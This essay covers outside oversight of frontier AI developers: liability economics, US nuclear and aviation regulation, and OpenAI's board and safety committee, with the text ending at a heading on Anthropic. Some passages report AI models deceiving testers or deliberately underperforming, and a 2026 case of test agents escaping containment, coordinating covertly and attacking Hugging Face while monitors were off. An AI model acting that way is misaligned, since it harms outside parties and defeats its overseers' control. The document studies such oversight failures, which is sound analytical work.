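# Government and Company Oversight of AI Development as a Safeguard for Safety

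## Why outside supervision of AI development is proposed

Oversight of AI development means checking the companies and agencies that build advanced artificial intelligence, to prevent their systems from causing serious harm. Boards of directors, outside testers, auditors, government institutes and regulators each do some of this work, and much of it is voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get more rigorous third-party scrutiny than AI systems do. Economists, lawyers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether more supervision would make AI safer and who should do it.

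### What there is to supervise

A *developer* is the company or agency that builds a model. In training, it fits the model to large amounts of data. It may then put the model to work on its own projects, such as writing code or doing research, before any customer sees it. This is *internal deployment*, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Release opens the model to customers or the public, and their use of it can turn up behaviour that nobody tested for. Most of the concern is about *frontier models*, general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones now in use. (Brundage and colleagues draw the line more widely and include any model up to a year behind.)

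Developers do a good deal of safety checking themselves. Many publish a *safety framework*, which states the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a limit. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a count of twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers also test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use them, which is called *pre-release evaluation*.

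An *oversight body* is an institution that checks the work of an AI developer or user it does not run. The body closest to a company is its own board. *Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors who have access inside a developer much like an employee's. *External auditors* check a developer against stated rules and report the result. An industry can also set up a *self-regulatory organisation*, which makes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a public agency.

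Governments can run testing institutes, which may have no power beyond what developers agree to. They can also run regulators with *statutory power*, which comes from an act of a legislature rather than an agreement or executive order. A regulator's strongest tool is *licensing*, a rule that nobody may release a product without official approval. Licensing is *de facto* when no law requires approval but firms cannot in practice do without it.

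*Independence* is the degree to which an overseer's funding, appointment, tenure and right to publish lie outside the control of those it oversees. Wallsten, drawing on older work in political science, argues that full independence is impossible because the founders of an institution build their own preferences into its structure when they create it. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

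### Who bears the loss

The oldest argument for supervision is that AI developers create risks they do not bear. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI and gives the example of an AI system helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI and notes that the private incentive to prevent such harm is weak.

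Courts could make a developer pay for harm after it happens, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens the incentive to take care. A party with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 as if it were liability for $30,000. In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a risk-neutral firm that has assets *y* worth less than *L*, and must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, minimises *x + p(x)y*. It therefore spends too little on safety, and it may also take up activities it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

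The gap is narrower under negligence law, where a firm that takes due care is not liable for the harm it causes. But negligence law narrows the gap less when the standard of due care is unsettled, as Brundage and colleagues say it is in AI.

The same reasoning applies to a single decision to release a model. Suppose a release earns the developer $10 billion but has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer can lose no more than its own $100 billion. The developer's expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so it expects to gain $8 billion overall and releases the model. Society's expected loss is 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. That is $10 billion more than the release earns, so society would choose not to release the model.

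Now suppose the release also brings $15 billion of benefit to other people. The total gain is then $25 billion against an expected loss of $20 billion, so blocking the release would be a mistake.

| | Developer | Society, no benefit to others | Society, $15 billion of benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $10 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected loss | $2 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
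| Balance | +$8 billion | −$10 billion | +$5 billion |
| Chance of harm at which the balance is zero | 10% | 1% | 2.5% |

These figures are hypothetical, but they show where an overseer could be useful. When the benefit to others is included, the developer and society disagree only if the chance of disaster is between 2.5% and 10%, so an overseer has to know roughly whether a model's risk is above or below 2.5%. If the benefit to others rose above $90 billion, the developer would be more cautious than society, and an overseer with only a veto could not improve the outcome.

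*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how often the cap on losses matters in practice by considering AI companies that suddenly owed $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Several startups, on mid-2025 figures, plausibly could not. Trout had earlier treated this cap as the industry's main distortion and was surprised to conclude that other pressures matter at least as much. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI probably would not behave much differently if their companies each had to keep $20 billion in cash. But a harm of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of every company on Trout's list, and advocates of supervision worry most about harms on that scale.

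Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the largest disasters, since nobody could collect them afterward, but still prefers courts to regulators. Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, each plaintiff would collect a further $20 million in punitive damages.

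Liability is a serious alternative to supervision, and the externality argument alone supports it just as well. Weil concedes that liability works badly if disasters come without near misses first. It also cannot address harms with a long chain of causes. For example, no court would hold Meta liable if it published a model, Chinese developers learned from it and drew closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurried in response, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone.

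### The penalty for waiting

In a competitive market, a developer that delays a model to test it longer gives its rivals time to take its customers, regardless of what the courts may do later.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-known case. Anthropic (2026) describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. The original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to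 avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

A company that has just loosened its own promise has an obvious reason to blame its rivals, so its explanation is weak evidence that competitive pressure was irresistible. Its decision is much better evidence that a promise one company can withdraw alone is worth little once keeping it becomes expensive. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thought market forces would push AI companies to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable.

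Supporters of outside supervision usually conclude that a rule has to bind every developer. Auditing always costs something, as Brundage and colleagues observe, so if only the careful companies submit to it, they bear the expense while the public stays exposed to the least careful. A national rule only partly solves this problem. Wallsten lists capable models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments regard AI as essential to their economic and strategic futures.

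### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can question a released model and study its answers, but the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the training records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Brundage and colleagues expect even less information to be public in the future. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, and they already withhold some details that criminals could use, such as those about biological threats. A sufficiently capable model might also deceive its testers or do badly on a test on purpose, so that its answers reveal less about what it can do.

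Internal deployment makes the problem worse because there is no release for outsiders to examine. A model that a company uses to automate its own research may be more capable than any model on sale, which makes it a target for theft. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that competition discourages companies from spending on the security such a model needs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders could better judge the likely size of an internal accident if they knew how much the model does by itself and how closely people watch it. Both papers accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information confidential.

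So publishing more will not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows an argument that George Akerlof made about used cars in 1970: when buyers cannot observe quality, sellers who invest in it get no reward. An audit is valuable in such a market because it is hard to fake. An auditor can also read the secret material and publish only a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

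The developer's own staff see everything about its systems, but they work for a company that profits when they approve a launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Brundage used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs an institute that campaigns for audits. He says of the companies, in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts."

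Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers find problems. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps in it, which the reviewers thought typical of the field. Brundage and colleagues add that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These few successes don't show how much reviewers missed.

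### The case against

The most common objection is that regulators know less than the people they would regulate. Weil makes this objection, as do those who would rather license private verifiers than empower an agency. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises their argument that agencies understand these systems less well than the companies building them and that fixed rules cannot keep pace. Even the European Union's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. Wallsten goes furthest: "For AI development, we don't yet know what, if anything, to govern." On this view, a rule written too early does lasting damage because investment and talent become organised around it.

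Supporters of supervision reply that experts can move to outside organisations. A commentary in Fortune (2026) concedes that most of them now work for the developers, but argues that a legal duty to use independent verifiers would create a market that draws engineers and evaluators away. Waiting also carries a risk. Wallsten describes a model by Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough to act before the industry gains enough political power to shape the rules in its own favour.

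The strength of this reply depends on what the overseer has to do. Checking whether a company ran the tests it says it ran takes competence, but not a deep theory of AI safety. The objection still mostly applies to licensing, which requires an agency to decide how much risk is too much. It also partly applies to Weil's alternative, because a jury must put a number on a catastrophe that could have happened. The jury knows more than a regulator only because an accident has already happened.

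Delay can also withhold benefits from others, such as the $15 billion in the release example. Weil points to American nuclear power, where stringent rules almost entirely stopped new development of an energy source much safer than coal or gas. Weil's answer to the claim that AI benefits third parties is to reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than give developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. Advocates of supervision can use the same answer, but it only addresses who should pay and does not help patients waiting for a blocked model. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would speed adoption, since a government agency or a bank could rely on one shared assessment instead of making its own. This expectation is reasonable but untested for frontier AI.

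Whoever holds power over AI may also abuse it. An official who can block a model can do so to punish a company or favour its rival. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes a 2026 dispute in which the US government cited national security against an Anthropic product and, by the company's account, showed almost none of its evidence. An article in Just Security argues that the public can trust neither states nor companies to protect it, and calls for several layers of independent boards, watchdogs and academic laboratories. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. However, spreading authority too thinly may leave nobody with enough power to block a model.

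Finally, an overseer can give false assurance. People may rely on a certificate and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. Brundage and colleagues expect the same gap in AI, where a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Reviewers also grow complacent. The World Economic Forum essay cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated system failed, although they had the information they needed to catch the fault. And if the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, as several current proposals would allow, the verifier has the same kind of conflict of interest that justified outside review.

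Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels, so that readers know how much a given audit can support. The lowest level represents the best of current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. They would also attach an expiry condition to each finding and set up a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that has supervised American accounting firms since 2002. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. A fallible reviewer can still do more good than harm, depending on how often it errs in each direction and how serious the consequences are.

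### What to ask of an overseer

An overseer's independence depends on who appoints it, who pays it, and who can remove it. Even a body with excellent staff can soften its findings if the developer decides whether to renew its contract. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including pooled or public funding and rotating assignments among auditors on a regulator's list. Government bodies are similarly exposed to political change. The US AI Safety Institute lasted about eighteen months before a new administration renamed it and, in Wallsten's account, transformed its mission.

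An overseer with access only to a public model is in a very different position from one that can also examine the model's weights, test versions without safeguards, or speak to the staff who argued against a launch. It matters just as much whether the overseer can examine models deployed internally or must wait for a release.

Some oversight bodies can only advise, while others can delay or forbid a release or order a model's withdrawal. A veto over release cannot prevent an accident that happens inside the company before release, and a formal power may be too drastic for anyone to use.

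OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its decisions private, as Just Security notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever refused anything. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues for publishing an overseer's decisions, how it reached them and the company's response, because published decisions create precedents and let other people find mistakes.

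## Two older regulators: nuclear power and aircraft in the United States

American agencies have supervised nuclear reactors and airliners for decades, and in that time they have been both too lax and too strict. They too know less about the technology than the companies they oversee.

### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that also ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these two jobs were incompatible within a single agency. One commissioner warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation could stop nuclear power before it got started.

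In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build Fermi 1, a reactor of a new type, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit group, the AEC kept the panel's report from the responsible congressional committee and from Michigan's governor. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC then granted a conditional permit. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, point out that no radiation escaped and that the incident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection.

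A dispute over emergency cooling damaged the AEC more. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs a backup supply to stop the fuel melting. In the 1960s utilities ordered much larger reactors, and experts realised that molten fuel in one might break through the containment building, which had been the last line of defence. Safety now depended on backup cooling that nobody had tested at scale. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho but moved money from that project to the fast breeder, a new reactor type it was keen to develop, despite complaints from its safety staff.

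Preliminary experiments in 1970 and 1971 used a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the core. Walker and Wellock stress that the model differed too much from a real reactor to prove the design unsafe. But the AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and it withheld the results even from Congress. When the news came out, critics demanded a halt to licensing. The AEC held 135 days of hearings, where its own experts disagreed in public.

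By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to split the agency. President Nixon wanted the split partly because he hoped a separate body would license plants faster during the energy crisis. The Energy Reorganization Act gave reactor development to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Officials who promoted reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. The NRC could write binding rules, refuse a construction permit or an operating licence, inspect plants and fine their owners.

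### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and sharply reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity got out, but about 144,000 people left their homes.

Later that year, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed people, including those at the regulator, more than equipment. It found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. When a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. According to Time's *Energy*, the operators' training had met NRC standards that the inquiry called shallow. The largest fine the law allowed was $155,000.

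The NRC had also missed a warning. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, notes that the Davis-Besse plant had essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. Walker and Wellock agree that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere and that nobody had put the information together or passed it on. The 1974 law had removed the formal conflict of interest, but the NRC still had some of the AEC's outlook.

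The NRC responded by stationing at least two inspectors permanently at every plant, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. It tightened operator training and set up an office to study incident reports. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

### The industry's own inspectors

The presidential inquiry also told the industry to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Thirty years later another presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, examined whether oil companies should copy INPO. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked.

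INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. Some were on loan from other utilities, but never from the one under inspection. INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a closed annual meeting, its president read out every grade to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it then and there. The industry's mutual insurer also saw the grades and charged plants with worse grades more. INPO matched industry salaries, so it had the experts that government inspectorates struggle to hire.

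The utilities accepted this because the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Most utilities at the time also had local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew.

INPO's reputation rests largely on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, but the plant shut down only when the NRC eventually ordered it to. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, an INPO panel condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

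American nuclear plants ran just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000, and workers' radiation exposure fell. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was tightening its own supervision over the same years, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

INPO's frankness depended on secrecy. *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC issued no public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The report found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

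Membership is also voluntary. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That is a fair description of the established utilities, all of which belong to INPO, but it may not apply to start-ups that have never run a reactor.

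### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to approve technical work on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this arrangement in 2011 as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. By then Boeing itself was choosing and managing the employees who approved its work for the FAA.

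Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, which gave it a reason to make MCAS sound minor.

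The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several cases in which information did not reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, while federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about it and did not report it. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the decision.

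Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about these changes when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way and killed 157 people.

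The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and what the committee's announcement called "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. So delegation explains only part of the failure, because some warnings did reach the FAA and its managers set them aside.

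Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with that employee's work breaks the law. The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates any work on the most critical design features. Congress kept delegation. Without it, the FAA would have had to hire a very large number of engineers.

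### The charge of over-regulation

A safety agency is blamed for accidents but not for power stations that are never built, so it has a reason to require too much. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a permit in 1956, had an operating licence by 1960 and spent about $39 million. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973, got their licence in 1990 and spent over $6 billion. Per megawatt, Seabrook cost more than 20 times as much as Yankee Rowe, or at least five times as much after adjusting for general inflation. Critics argue that such requirements lead to deaths by keeping coal plants running in place of safer reactors.

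Regulation was only one cause. Longstreth and colleagues also list weaker growth in electricity demand, higher labour costs and financing problems, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. In the 2000s the NRC hired about a third more staff for an expected boom, but cheap gas and a recession ended it. A reform meant to speed up construction also caused delays. It combined the construction and operating licences, which meant that 180 small design changes at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had to go through a formal amendment process.

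In the 1990s the NRC was both too harsh and too lenient. In a 1994 survey commissioned by utilities, 41% of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Three years later GAO criticised the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. After a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third, the NRC introduced a system in 2000 that ranks problems by how much they matter for safety. The industry praised the system, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic.

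The latest reforms go much further. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks." He ordered a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months and deadlines for licensing decisions. More than 25 new sets of rules followed. In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, and in July it proposed relaxing the requirement that plants keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable even when it is already below the legal limits.

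Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a reactor developer, in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. This is good evidence that some of the earlier delay was waste, but it doesn't yet show how faster reviews affect safety, because most of the reactors concerned have not been built.

Longstreth and colleagues, who favour faster licensing, fear that the agency will lose its independence under the changes. The president dismissed one of its commissioners, and the White House now reviews its draft rules. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who supports nuclear power, worries that such moves will undermine public support. Longstreth and colleagues add that a start-up facing bankruptcy has good reason to attempt a risky demonstration, and that staff who lack the resources to meet a deadline tend to get round it,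 for example by starting the clock later. They recommend more staff and narrower reforms.

### What carries over to AI

The FAA borrows experts from Boeing, and a 2020 law requires the agency to approve each one and the company to report specified facts. An AI regulator that borrows experts from developers could adopt both rules. A developer's own testers who find something alarming shortly before a launch are in much the same position as the experts the FAA borrows from Boeing.

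Nuclear licensing also starts early, with the owner needing one approval to build a reactor and another before loading fuel. A similar rule for AI would cover internal deployment as well as release.

INPO's peer pressure would be harder to reproduce among AI companies. A disaster at one might well bring strict rules for all, so each has some interest in the others' safety. But AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret, and a company might expect to gain from a rival's disgrace. The Deepwater Horizon commission saw a similar obstacle in the oil industry, whose companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities and have more secrets to protect.

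A bigger difference is that AI develops faster. The NRC's 18-month review is quick for a plant that may run for 40 years or more, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in those 18 months. Inspections every two years, like INPO's, would miss some of them. An AI overseer would therefore have to focus more on how a company tests and approves its models, and less on any single model.

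AI also lacks agreed tests. The four-second assumption about pilots was wrong, but it could be tested in a simulator, where the problem did show up. Engineers testing emergency cooling knew that the water had to reach the core. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI model will deceive its users.

Finally, regulators learn from accidents. Airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by the early 1990s, though by then they flew at least ten times as much. Nuclear regulators had few accidents to study and relied more on calculation. A 1975 study for the NRC estimated that reactors posed very small risks compared with fires or plane crashes. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, so reports of small failures would be especially valuable.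 Companies have reasons to keep such reports to themselves. INPO addressed this problem by removing the plant's name before it sent the lessons to other members.

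## Company boards with a safety duty: OpenAI and Anthropic

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, a power the Federal Aviation Administration did not have over Boeing even though it could ground the company's aircraft. Directors can also ask for almost any company document, long before there is a product to inspect. Most boards use these powers on behalf of shareholders, but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders feared the harm advanced AI might do, gave some of these powers to people with a duty to the public.

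### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and kept the charity's board in charge of it. Microsoft and the other investors could earn a limited return but did not elect the directors. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

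On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

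The board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman. But much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and they could leave for Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. According to the New York Times, the director Helen Toner told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible for a charity, but it did not persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

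Even directors who were willing to lose the company had to consider where its work would go. Let *r* be the risk from the staff's work at OpenAI, and *r′* the risk from the same people working at Microsoft, whose board had no special duty to put safety first. If a share *q* of them move and continue the work, the risk afterward is roughly *q × r′*, so the dismissal makes the public safer only if *q × r′* is less than *r*. If the more than 90% of staff who threatened to leave had all moved, the dismissal would have reduced the risk only if the work was at most about 10% more dangerous at Microsoft. This calculation ignores the time they would have lost in moving, and some of them may have been bluffing.

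The dispute may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors depended on the man they were supposed to supervise for much of their information. They never published evidence that might have won over his staff.

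### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made the committee independent of management. The Decoder listed the members at that point: Zico Kolter, the chair, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal who had stayed on the board. Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt a release. Kolter said its concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

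The committee's authority became firmer in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI holds charitable assets, and Delaware, whose law governs it, could have challenged the plan in court, but both agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware announced its conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a similar memorandum with the company.

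Under the California memorandum, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's committee can order precautions up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend every board meeting and receives the same safety information as the directors. SecurityWeek points out that Kolter is the only person named in the document besides the attorney general.

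Only the nonprofit can appoint or remove the company's directors. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or any loss of its right to appoint directors. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The 2023 board had no such agreement with an outside official when the staff threatened to leave. However, the memorandum gives the attorney general no part in decisions about individual models.

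The nonprofit and the company have almost the same directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, notes that Kolter is the only director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Altman sits on both. So when the nonprofit considers removing the company's directors, most of the people voting are deciding whether to remove themselves. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September OpenAI had not named one, and it had added to both boards two directors whose companies are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum also does not protect Kolter's tenure. It names him as chair at the time of the restructuring and requires notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

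The committee has used its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." The committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and Kolter said nobody had pushed back. His sworn testimony is much better evidence of oversight than a written description of the committee's powers. But OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long or why. The company may have accepted the requests because it respects the committee, or because the delays did it little harm.

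### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents (copies of its models working on separate tasks) apart from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

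OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its tests three days later. The software that monitors models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police.

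The power to halt a release did not help here because the models were still in testing. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have acted earlier if somebody had told it about the warnings. By September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone had. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the break-in.

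OpenAI's safety framework was also out of date. The company had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, and had put off deciding what safeguards a model at the highest danger level, "critical", would need. It then judged that its next model, Astra, had reached that level in cyberattacks. It paused some of Astra's training and testing, and announced new safeguards and a revision of the framework in August. The committee therefore had no earlier standard for a model this dangerous when it reviewed Astra.

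### Anthropic's trust and its founders

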